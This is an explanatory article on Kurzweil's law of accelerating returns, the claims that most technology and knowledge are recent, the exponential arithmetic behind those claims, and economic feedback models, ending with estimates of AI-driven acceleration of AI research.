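# The law of accelerating returns and the claim that most of today's technology is recent

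## What the law and the two popular claims say

The law of accelerating returns is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that the pace of technological progress rises exponentially because people use the tools of one stage to build the next. Kurzweil treats technology as one case of a wider rule that also covers biological evolution.

People make two looser claims alongside the law. The recency claim is that most of today's technology, or most of today's knowledge, dates from recent years. The career claim is that technology now changes so fast that an engineer will see several new fields in one working life. Both are older than Kurzweil's law. People defend all three with the word "exponential", and much of the confusion about them arises because people don't specify what is growing.

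### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil first proposed the law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and set it out step by step in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argues that an evolutionary process uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next. He infers from this positive feedback that the rate of progress rises exponentially, that is, by a constant percentage per unit of time. He holds that the "returns" of the process, meaning speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power, also rise exponentially. Returns are what a user gets out of a technology, not the number of inventions.

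In a second feedback loop, people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and the growth rate itself begins to grow exponentially. Kurzweil's main example is computing. By his figures, the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil concedes that exponential growth from any single method eventually ends, as a rabbit population in a new habitat stops growing when food runs out. He calls such a method a paradigm; one example is shrinking the transistors on a flat chip, which produced Moore's law. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. As it levels off, researchers and investors turn to a successor, which starts its own S-curve. On this view, overall growth is a "cascade of S-curves".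 *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) gives the vacuum tube as an example. Engineers shrank tubes through the 1950s until the tubes could get no smaller and still hold a vacuum. By then, around 1960, transistors already had a strong niche in portable radios.

A cascade of S-curves gives exponential growth only if each new paradigm raises the ceiling by about the same factor as the last one and arrives at regular intervals. Ceilings of 100, 200, 300 and 400 at equal intervals also form a cascade, but the growth is linear. Kurzweil expects multiples because innovators aim for them, rather than trying to make a chip faster by a fixed number of calculations. He adds that the process draws on "relatively unbounded" resources, which are its own improving tools and the variety of the world around it. These are reasons to hope for a new paradigm, but they don't determine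 how much it will raise the ceiling or when it will arrive.

Kurzweil also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate". If the first decade runs at twice the rate of the year 2000, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth, the century's total is 20,460 years' worth. The same sum run backwards gives the whole twentieth century about 20 years' worth, the figure he used in 2004 (in 2001 he had said 25). If the rate climbs smoothly instead of jumping at the start of each decade, the total for the twenty-first century is about 14,800 years. Both totals assume that the doubling time is ten years and stays there, and that some unit exists for counting a "year of progress". These assumptions matter far more than the choice between smooth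 and stepped growth.

Kurzweil expanded the theory to book length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and returned to it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini point to a predecessor, the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 worked out a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal extraction. Adams later extended it to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

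### The growth curves

Kurzweil's law involves three kinds of growth, and a fourth often comes up in arguments about it. They are easiest to tell apart by their doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. A quantity that grows 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years.

| Kind of growth | A small series, one value per period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | Stays the same |
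| Double exponential | 1, 2, 8, 128, 32,768 | Halves with every period |
| Hyperbolic | 10, 12, 15, 20, 30, 60, then no finite value | Halves with every doubling |
| Logistic (S-curve) | 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91, towards 100 | Constant at first, then lengthens; near the ceiling no doubling is left |

In the double exponential series, the quantity doubles once in the first period, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. It soon becomes enormous, but it has a finite value at every date. The hyperbolic series, which is 60 divided by the number of periods left before period six, grows more slowly at first but grows without limit as period six approaches. It takes three periods to go from 10 to 20, one and a half to go from 20 to 40, and three quarters of a period to go from 40 to 80. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before,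 infinitely many of them fit in before period six.

The logistic series causes the most trouble in practice because its first four values, 1, 2, 4 and 7, nearly match those of the exponential series. With only the early part of the record and ordinary measurement error, an observer cannot tell whether a ceiling is coming. Kurzweil agrees that single paradigms reach a ceiling, but he denies that the cascade of paradigms will, at least this century.

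Kurzweil uses "the singularity" to mean a future period, which he expects to begin in the mid-2040s, when technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. He borrows the word from mathematics, where it marks a point at which a value grows without limit. Of the four curves, only the hyperbolic one has such a point. The growth rates Kurzweil predicts stay finite, and he expects the change to look like a rupture only to people who have not merged with their machines.

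### The recency claim

The American writer Alvin Toffler made a much-repeated version of the claim that most of today's technology is recent in *Future Shock* (1970). He divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of sixty-two years each, of which people spent 650 in caves. Writing has linked one lifetime to the next for only the last seventy, masses of people have seen print for only the last six, and the electric motor has existed for only the last two. Toffler assigned "the overwhelming majority of all the material goods we use in daily life" to the 800th lifetime, which ran from about 1908 to 1970.

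Toffler gives no count of goods to support this claim, and his wording is narrower than the popular version. It covers only the goods that people in rich industrial countries use in daily life, not every technology in existence. The wording also leaves open what counts as a new good. A kitchen knife could count as old, because knives have existed for thousands of years, or as new, because the stainless steel in its blade is a twentieth-century product. Any test of Toffler's claim therefore depends heavily on how the tester counts.

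Toffler also repeats what he calls a "frequently noted" saying that 90 percent of all the scientists who ever lived are now alive. Richard Hamming, the source of the career claim below, showed with a short calculation that this follows from steady exponential growth in the number of scientists. The saying is only about the number of scientists, so it could be true even if each one discovers less than a scientist did a century ago. The economist Kenneth Boulding, whom Toffler quotes, made a similar but broader statement that, for many statistical series on human activity, the date that splits history into two equal halves lies "well within living memory".

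All these statements compare a stock, the total accumulated so far, with a flow, the amount added per year or other period. Suppose inventors produce 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 inventions in five successive periods. The stock runs 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, and the last period accounts for 16 of the 31, more than half. If they instead produce 10 in every period, the stock runs 10, 20, 30, 40, 50. It doubles twice, but the last period accounts for only a fifth of it, and each new period's share is smaller than the one before. So neither a growing stock nor a single doubling is evidence of acceleration. For the recency claim to hold year after year, the flow has to keep growing too.

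Toffler's reason for expecting that is close to the one Kurzweil later made into a law. "Technology feeds on itself," Toffler wrote. Someone has a workable idea, someone puts it to practical use, the result spreads through society, and its spread prompts new ideas. Each new machine can also combine with existing ones, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of machines.

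### The career claim

The mathematician Richard Hamming (1995) opened a course for graduate students at the Naval Postgraduate School by telling them that knowledge had doubled about every 17 years since Newton's time. He said that about half of what their other courses taught them would be obsolete within 15 years, and he proposed "learning to learn" as the way to deal with this.

His main evidence was his own career. When he arrived at Bell Labs in 1946, vacuum tubes were important there, so he studied them. Within a few years he was doing calculations for the colleagues who were developing the transistor, and the transistor made much of what he had learned about tubes useless. He had trained as a mathematician but had never taken a course in numerical analysis, the study of how to compute approximate answers. At the Labs he had to teach himself that, along with computers, a good deal of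 physics and chemistry, and some social science and biology.

Hamming (1997) makes the career claim more directly in *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, the printed version of the course. He urges students to develop "the ability to learn new fields of knowledge when they arise" so that they are not left behind, as "so many good engineers" are. He also calculates that, with a doubling time of 17 years, there will be four times as much technical knowledge after 34 years, when many of the students would be near the high point of their careers.

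Three changes are mixed together here: knowledge grows, part of what an engineer knows goes out of date, and new fields appear. Hamming gives a number for each, but none of them shows how many new fields one engineer will meet. He reports the 15-year figure as hearsay ("it is claimed by many"). He estimated that science had grown from one subject in Newton's day, natural philosophy, to something like 10,000 specialties. But an engineer can spend forty years inside one of those specialties. The growth might mean that fields are getting narrower, in which case each person would see less of the change. Hamming's own working life fits the career claim well, but he ran a computing service for a whole laboratory, which exposed him to more new subjects than most engineers meet.

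He also did not think the growth could last. Doubling every 17 years for another 340 years would turn 10,000 specialties into about 10 billion, and he told the class that nobody would believe that. His warning applied to the students' working lives.

### Which quantity grows

"Progress is exponential" can mean exponential growth in the stock of inventions or knowledge, in the amount added each year, in the performance of devices, or in the benefit to people. Some of these can be true while others are false.

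Suppose engineers make one improvement to a machine each year, and each one doubles its speed. After ten years the flow of improvements is still one a year, the stock is ten, and the machine is 1,024 times faster. This example uses Kurzweil's own premise that improvements multiply instead of adding. Computer speed can therefore grow exponentially even if the flow of new ideas does not rise.

A flow can also grow quickly without any measured improvement in performance. Toffler writes that Europe published about 1,000 book titles a year before 1500 and 120,000 a year by 1950, but he grants that not every book adds to knowledge, and a count of titles doesn't measure whether anything works better.

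Performance can also accelerate without benefits accelerating. To show acceleration, Toffler lists speed records: over 400 miles an hour in the air by 1938, about double that twenty years later, and 18,000 miles an hour in orbit in the 1960s. Only a few astronauts could travel at orbital speed, and it did not make everyday travel faster. Even when everybody gets the better device, they may gain less than its specification suggests. If each doubling of performance adds the same amount to a user's life, then performance of 1, 2, 4, 8 yields benefits of 1, 2, 3, 4, so exponential growth in performance produces only linear growth in benefit.

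Kurzweil's 2001 essay gives a doubling time of about ten years for the overall rate of technical progress and one year for the computing speed that a dollar buys. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. The ten-year figure describes how often one basic method replaces another, which is a flow, and the one-year figure describes the performance of devices. Nearly all the good data are about device performance, but the claim of 20,000 years of progress rests on the ten-year figure.

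## What exponential growth would imply: the arithmetic of "most of it is recent"

If a stock of technology or knowledge has grown exponentially, most of it must be recent, and only the doubling time decides how recent. Call the doubling time D. The stock was half its present size D years ago, a quarter of it 2D years ago, and a fraction 2^(−t/D) of it t years ago. People have added the rest since then, so the share of the stock created in the last t years is

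1 − 2^(−t/D)

When the period t equals the doubling time D, the recent share is one half. The recency claim, read as "more than half", therefore holds only for periods longer than the doubling time. A share of 90 percent takes about 3.32 doubling times, because the total must grow tenfold and 2 to the power 3.32 is about 10.

| How the stock grows | Share from last 10 years | Share from last 20 years | Share from last 40 years | Years that hold the newest 90% |
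|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 10 years | 50% | 75% | 94% | 33 |
| Doubles every 17 years | 33% | 56% | 80% | 56 |
| Doubles every 35 years | 18% | 33% | 55% | 116 |
| Same amount every year, 1700 to 2000 | 3% | 7% | 13% | 270 |

The last row shows linear growth. In 2000, the gap between 13 percent and 80 percent would make it easy to tell from exponential growth. In 1750, though, the linear stock was only fifty years old, and 80 percent of it had been added in the previous forty years. A single observation that most of a stock is recent therefore fits a young linear process as well as an exponential one. To tell them apart, an observer needs the share at two or more dates, because it stays constant under exponential growth and falls under linear growth.

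The formula also assumes that nothing goes out of use. If old items do, the remaining stock is even younger. With Hamming's 15-year half-life of knowledge and a 17-year doubling time, 97 percent of the knowledge still current would be less than forty years old.

### Hamming's check

Hamming used this kind of arithmetic to check whether two popular sayings could both be true: that knowledge doubles every 17 years, and that 90 percent of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now. The slides for his course, *Hamming on Hamming* (2004), give the equations.

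He assumed that the number of scientists grows exponentially and that each scientist adds the same amount of knowledge per year. The total stock of knowledge then grows at the same percentage rate as the number of scientists, which is a little over 4 percent a year if the number doubles every 17 years. He also assumed that people live for 55 years after becoming scientists. The scientists now alive are then those who started in the last 55 years, and they make up 1 − 2^(−55/17), or 89 percent, of all scientists who have ever lived. For the share to be exactly 90 percent, they would have to live for 56.5 years after becoming scientists.

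Hamming liked such calculations partly because they forced him to decide what "lifetime" meant. That choice affects the answer. If a scientist counts only during a working life of 40 years, 80 percent of all the scientists who ever worked are working now. Variation in lifespan matters less. If half of all scientists live 35 years after starting work and the other half live 75, the average is still 55, and the share alive is 86 percent.

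The two statements are compatible, but both could still be false, and they aren't independent. Hamming supported the 17-year doubling time with the growth of libraries, the growth in the number of scientists, and the growth of the Bell Labs staff, which doubled at about that pace during his thirty years there despite hiring freezes. Two of those three measures count people, so to some extent he was comparing the growth in the number of scientists with itself.

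Growth in the number of scientists implies equal growth in knowledge only if each scientist produces as much as ever. If output per scientist instead halves every 34 years, the number of scientists still doubles every 17 years and 89 percent of them are still alive, but the stock of knowledge doubles only every 34 years. After forty years the stock has slightly more than doubled, and 56 percent of it is new instead of 80 percent. The measured rates do differ. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, give 12 years as the doubling time of the scientific literature, while the Future of Life Institute's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* gives about 18 years for the number of scientists.

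### A forty-year career

With a 17-year doubling time, the stock of knowledge grows 5.1-fold over an engineer's forty-year career, so about 80 percent of what exists at retirement was added during that career. Hamming told his naval students that anyone who expected to be chief of staff in 39 years would need five times as much knowledge to run the Navy. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had made a similar statement in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), writing that a young scientist would find, at the end of a career, that 80 to 90 percent of all scientific work had taken place "before his very eyes" (passage reprinted by Today in Science History). With the 15-year doubling time that Price had observed, that range corresponds to careers of 35 to 50 years.

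If the stock doubles every 17 years and is 1 at the start of a 40-year career, it is 2 after 17 years, 4 after 34 and 5.1 after 40. The last six years add 1.1, slightly more than the first seventeen did.

These figures describe the whole stock of knowledge, but each engineer works with only part of it. Hamming's numbers allow an estimate of how much one specialty grows. He thought science had gone from a single subject around 1700 to about 10,000 specialties by 1995, which is a doubling every 22 years. If knowledge doubled every 17 years over the same period, knowledge per specialty doubled only about every 73 years. Over a forty-year career it would grow by a little under half, while knowledge as a whole would grow fivefold. Hamming was sure only that the number of specialties was above 1,000 and almost certainly below 100,000. With 1,000 specialties, the average specialty would double in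 size during a career, and with 100,000 it would grow by about 7 percent.

### Kurzweil's 20,000 years

Kurzweil applies the same arithmetic to the rate of progress when he claims that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress. If that rate doubles every ten years and always has, accumulated progress doubles every ten years too.

The stepped sum comes closest to Kurzweil's figures. It applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Starting from 2000, it gives 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate by 2010, 60 by 2020 and 100 by 2025, so a century of progress takes 25 calendar years. By the same method, the 1990s contribute 10 years of progress, the 1980s 5 and the 1970s 2.5. The table compares this count with smooth doubling.

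| | Each decade at its final rate | Smooth doubling | Kurzweil in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in the 21st century, in years at the 2000 rate | 20,460 | 14,800 | about 20,000 |
| Calendar years needed for the next 100 years of progress | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| Progress in the 20th century, in years at the 2000 rate | 20 | 14 | about 25 |

Neither method gives 25 years for the twentieth century, a figure Kurzweil also used in *The Singularity*, a talk published on the website Edge. He may have rounded loosely. But he also wrote in 2001 that the acceleration was itself accelerating, which would mean doublings took longer in the past. Progress in earlier decades would then have been closer to today's rate, and the twentieth century would add up to more than 20 years.

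That second acceleration would change the forecast far more than it changes the past. Suppose the rate of progress is doubling once per decade in 2000, and that this growth rate itself doubles every fifty years. With smooth growth, the twentieth century then amounts to 18 years of progress instead of 14, but the twenty-first amounts to about 12 million instead of 14,800. Kurzweil's 20,000 assumes steady doubling and leaves out the second acceleration that he says is under way. His figure could also be too high. If the rate doubles every twenty years instead of every ten, the first method gives 1,240 years of progress for the twenty-first century.

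*How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, concludes from a little calculation that the claim must be wrong, though it sounded roughly plausible at first. Doubling every ten years means growth of about 7 percent a year. By the recency formula, the decade from 1992 to 2002 would then contain as much progress as all of human history before it, back to a million years BC.

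Anyone who thinks that farming, writing and steam power add up to more than one recent decade has to reject a doubling time that has always been ten years. Kurzweil avoids this objection because he does not hold that the doubling time was constant. He wrote that a paradigm shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and a few years by 2001. Going from 150 years to 3, for example, takes fewer than six halvings, whereas a halving every decade would have produced a hundred. On his own account, then, the ten-year figure can only describe recent times.

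A narrower version of the objection still holds, because one can doubt what the arithmetic implies for the twentieth century without holding any view on the Stone Age. If the century amounts to 20 years of progress and the 1990s supplied 10 of them, then the 1990s brought as much progress as the previous nine decades, which included the aeroplane, antibiotics, nuclear power and the transistor. If the total is 25 years, Kurzweil's other figure, the 1990s still supplied 40 percent of the century's progress.

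Measuring progress in years at the 2000 rate also makes the future sound stranger than the arithmetic requires. In the mailing-list message *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Jim Fehlinger (2000) fitted a smooth curve to the 20,000 years and found that the years from 2000 to 2040 would contain 237 years of progress at the 2000 rate. If the same curve held earlier, the years from 1960 to 2000 contained 237 years of progress at the 1960 rate, and Fehlinger had lived through most of that period.

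His example was Robert Heinlein's 1956 novel *The Door into Summer*, in which household robots exist by 1970. On the fitted curve, more than 300 years of progress at the 1956 rate had occurred by 2000, yet consumers still had no robot to clean the house. Either the curve overstates progress or a "year of progress" represents less change than the phrase suggests.

### The same share at every date

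The formula 1 − 2^(−t/D) does not depend on the date. Hamming noted that the relationship in his own calculation "applies for all time" as long as its assumptions hold. If a subject had been doubling every 17 years, a natural philosopher in 1700 could have correctly said that most of it was less than a lifetime old, and so could successors in 1800 and 1900. Steady exponential growth therefore makes the recency claim true, but equally true at earlier dates. More is added each year now than in 1700, but the existing stock has grown in the same proportion.

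The share of technology that is recent would differ between the present and earlier periods only if the doubling time were changing. That share would be higher now than a century ago if the doubling time has shrunk, as Kurzweil asserts, and lower if it has lengthened. Using the recency claim as evidence of acceleration therefore requires showing that the share has risen, but the popular versions give it for only one date.

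The doubling time has to lengthen eventually. Hamming projected 10 billion specialties 340 years ahead, which is more than one for each person now alive. The slower 22-year doubling that his own figures imply still gives about 400 million. He also argued that the number of scientists can't keep doubling, because eventually everyone would have to be a scientist. If one person in a thousand were a scientist and the population stayed constant, that would happen after ten doublings, or 170 years. Price concluded in 1963 that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century off.

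Hamming's book gives the simplest model of such a limit, the logistic curve, in which growth is proportional both to the present size of the stock and to the room left below the ceiling. If a stock starts out doubling every 17 years, the last forty years account for 80 percent of it while it is far below the ceiling, 67 percent when it reaches half the ceiling, and 29 percent when it reaches 90 percent of the ceiling. With "recent" meaning the last forty years, the claim that most of the stock is recent becomes false once the stock passes about three quarters of its ceiling, even though it is still growing.

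## Why progress might speed itself up: models of feedback

The arithmetic behind the recency claim assumes exponential growth. Kurzweil expects such growth because of feedback, in which people use today's technology to make tomorrow's. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a collection of his essays, uses computers as an example. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, but they now work at computers that fill in many details of the next generation's design. Whether such feedback produces exponential growth depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next one.

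### Kurzweil's equations

The 2001 essay by Kurzweil includes a small mathematical model of computing. V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that people add to knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = C1 × W

dW/dt = C2 × V

Here C1 and C2 are constants, and dW/dt is the knowledge added per unit of time. Kurzweil writes the second equation as a running total that starts from zero. With no knowledge at the start the total would stay at zero forever, so the model also needs a starting stock, W0. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = kW, where k is C1 × C2. The solution is

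W = W0 × e^(kt)

where e is about 2.718. This is plain exponential growth, with a doubling time of 0.69/k. If k is 0.23 per year, knowledge and computing power both double every three years and go on doing so.

Kurzweil needed more than this, because his figures show the doubling time falling from three years early in the twentieth century to one year at its end. He therefore adds N, the money people spend on computing, and lets it grow exponentially at a rate c. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N × V, the total computing power in use:

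dW/dt = k × e^(ct) × W

The constant k now includes the starting level of spending. Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate is k × e^(ct), which itself grows exponentially. Adding up that rate from the start to time t gives the logarithm of W/W0, so

W = W0 × exp[(k/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]

where exp[x] means e to the power x. This is a double exponential, as Kurzweil intended.

The formula printed in his essay has a different form, V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t). Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula reduces to Ca times a constant raised to t squared. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential too, but its growth rate rises linearly. The table compares the two, with constants chosen so that both double in the first period.

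| Period | Printed formula, 2^(t²) | Correct solution, 2^(2^t − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 512 | 128 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 34 million | 2.1 billion |
| 6 | 69 billion | 9.2 billion billion |

The printed formula gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 doublings in successive periods, while the correct solution gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The error doesn't affect Kurzweil's forecasts, because he based them on a separate formula, a true double exponential that he fitted to the data.

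A more serious problem is that the model predicts far more acceleration than Kurzweil found. In the model, the growth rate of computing power rises in proportion to spending. Kurzweil's doubling times imply that this rate tripled between 1930, the middle of his first period, and 2000. To match that, spending on computing could have grown by only 1.6 percent a year, while the industry went from punched-card machines to hundreds of millions of personal computers. If spending had doubled every decade, the growth rate would have risen 128-fold, and by 2000 computing power per dollar would have been doubling every nine days.

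### The hidden premise

Both versions of the model assume that doubling the stock of knowledge doubles the rate at which people add to it. Economists measure this effect by the elasticity of new ideas, the percentage by which the output of new ideas rises when the existing stock rises by one percent and research effort stays the same. Kurzweil's equations implicitly set this elasticity to one.

The economist Paul Romer made the same assumption in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), an influential model in which growth comes from people paid to do research. New ideas per year are proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by the stock of existing ideas. Charles Jones objected in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the growth rate should then rise with the number of researchers. The number of American scientists and engineers in research had grown about fivefold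 between 1950 and the late 1980s, and economic growth had not sped up. Jones replaced Romer's equation with a more general one:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, L is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ is the elasticity of new ideas. Romer's model is the special case in which φ and λ both equal one.

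Suppose a field starts with 100 ideas and a fixed number of researchers, who initially add 10 ideas a year. The table shows how many years each successive doubling of the stock of ideas takes.

| Elasticity | 100 to 200 | 200 to 400 | 400 to 800 | 800 to 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 | 23.4 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

With an elasticity of one, the stock of ideas grows by the same percentage each year. With 0.5, the annual output of ideas keeps rising (it is 20 when the stock reaches 400), but the stock's percentage growth slows. With 1.5, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the stock reaches infinity in year 20.

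Kurzweil's verbal argument, that each stage supplies better tools for the next, shows only that the elasticity is above zero. If the elasticity is 0.5, researchers with four times the ideas are twice as productive, but growth still fades. Something else would have to raise the elasticity to one. There is reason to expect it to be lower, because people tend to find the easiest improvements first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that evidence from industries as different as farming and semiconductors puts it well below one.

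The difference may be hard to see in a short record. With an elasticity of 0.9, each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the one before. After ten doublings, the stock is about a thousand times larger, but the doubling time has only doubled.

Exponential growth can continue with an elasticity φ below one if research effort keeps rising. In Jones's model, if effort grows by n percent a year, the growth rate of the stock settles at λ × n/(1 − φ). With φ at 0.5, λ at one and effort growing 5 percent a year, the stock ends up growing 10 percent a year. Data on the stock alone could not distinguish this from Romer's case, in which effort is constant and the elasticity is one. But exponential growth fades in Jones's case once effort stops growing, while in Romer's it continues.

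An elasticity even slightly below one also removes the double exponential from Kurzweil's second model, because exponentially growing spending then leads eventually to plain exponential growth. Suppose the elasticity is 0.9, spending doubles every decade, and computing power is doubling every three years in 1930. By 2000 computing power doubles about once a year, as Kurzweil reported, but it then stays at that pace. This version fits the middle of his record less well, with a doubling time of about 1.3 years in the late 1950s where Kurzweil gives two. The value of 0.9 was chosen to match the two ends of the record and is not an estimate, but the example shows that a doubling time that fell from three years to one need not keep falling.

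### New ideas as combinations of old ones

Some economists and physicists have looked for reasons the elasticity might be above one. They start from Toffler's point about the number of possible combinations. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If a fixed share of untried pairs turned into new ideas every year, the number of new ideas per year would rise roughly with the square of the existing stock. That is an elasticity of two, at which the stock would become infinite at a finite date.

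Martin Weitzman built a growth theory on such pairs in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), but his model does not reach infinity, because developing and testing each combination costs money. Once there are more promising pairs than anyone can afford to try, the pace of progress depends on research spending, and additional pairs make little difference.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, allow combinations of any size. Ten elements then have 1,023 combinations, and each further element roughly doubles the number. If a constant fraction of them succeeds, the number of elements M follows

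dM/dt = r × 2^M

where r is a constant. Suppose there are ten elements and people are adding new ones at a rate of one a year. The solution reaches infinity after about 17 months, because the waiting time for each new element is half the previous one.

Bellina and colleagues point out that the infinity disappears if the system moves in steps. With one step a year, the same ten elements become 11, then 13, 21 and 2,069. In the fifth year the total has 620 digits, but it is still finite. In the smooth version, people can use a new element the moment it exists, so the waiting times can shrink to zero. In the stepped version, they have to wait a full year. Bellina and colleagues think steps are closer to reality, because real inventions are separate events.

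Using discrete time removes the singularity, but growth still explodes, and a 620-digit number of inventions is no more believable than an infinite one. A plausible forecast requires a limit on growth, such as Weitzman's development costs. Bellina and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such limits and therefore can't predict when growth will slow.

They also mention a singularity date that has now passed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the world's population and found that the curve would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The population on that day was a little over eight billion. The calculated date also depends heavily on the last data point. The same method would have put the singularity 300 years ahead in Charlemagne's time and only 30 years ahead in Napoleon's.

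Combinations can also produce ordinary exponential growth. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of American patents has grown exponentially since about 1860. But they found that the number of technology codes, the categories that patent examiners assign to inventions, rose in a nearly straight line until 1980. In their model, each new code multiplies the number of workable combinations by a constant, so a steady arrival of new codes produces exponential growth in patents. The explosion occurs only when the combinations can themselves be combined.

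Kurzweil's own model has the same difficulty. He calls its assumption that computing power, V, is proportional to knowledge, W, conservative, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. A better way of wiring a chip and a better processor design, for example, each multiply the chip's speed. But if every fixed addition to knowledge doubles computing power, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, the result is Bellina's equation, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil says that growth rates will stay finite, so he needs the proportional assumption to avoid this result, not just to be conservative.

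### How strong the feedback is in AI research

An elasticity above one seems most plausible in artificial intelligence, because AI can do some of the research that improves it. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, and colleagues adapted Jones's model to it. In their version, the stock of ideas is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. They ask whether AI progress would show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

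The model has two feedback loops. In the first, better algorithms may make further improvements easier or harder to find, as in any field. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which help find further improvements. The strength of each loop is an elasticity, and the two are added together. If the first loop contributes 0.5 and the second 0.3, the total is 0.8 and progress fades once the other inputs stop growing. If the second loop strengthens to 0.6, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates even if those inputs don't grow.

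Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how strong the AI loop has to be for acceleration to sustain itself. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, and therefore that a given percentage increase in effort produces the same percentage increase in efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Those 4.5 points would have to double research effort in turn, which requires about 15 percent higher research productivity per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

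They estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded.

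This result is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues present it as a rough calculation and think the fourfold figure, which comes from staff describing their own work, is very likely too high. Staff also gave that figure for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. On the other hand, the 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been increasing.

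The threshold is uncertain too. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding work by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If so, each unit of effort has brought less progress than they calculated, and the threshold is higher. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

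Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training a model takes 50 units of computing in each of two stages, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that stage to 5 units lowers the total from 100 to 55. Cutting it to zero lowers the total to 50, and further progress then depends on improving the other stage. Developers may also run short of data, or of computing power for experiments.

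METR has since spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

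Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates the pace has doubled, but thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes around 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. It cautions that the scores may overstate the real improvement because they come from tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't verify much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how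 much.

The pace of progress can double even if the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself. In Jones's formula, raising the total elasticity from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles the growth rate that a given growth in inputs can support, but growth would still fade if the inputs stopped growing. Anthropic's inputs are still growing, so we can't tell from its record what would happen if they stopped.

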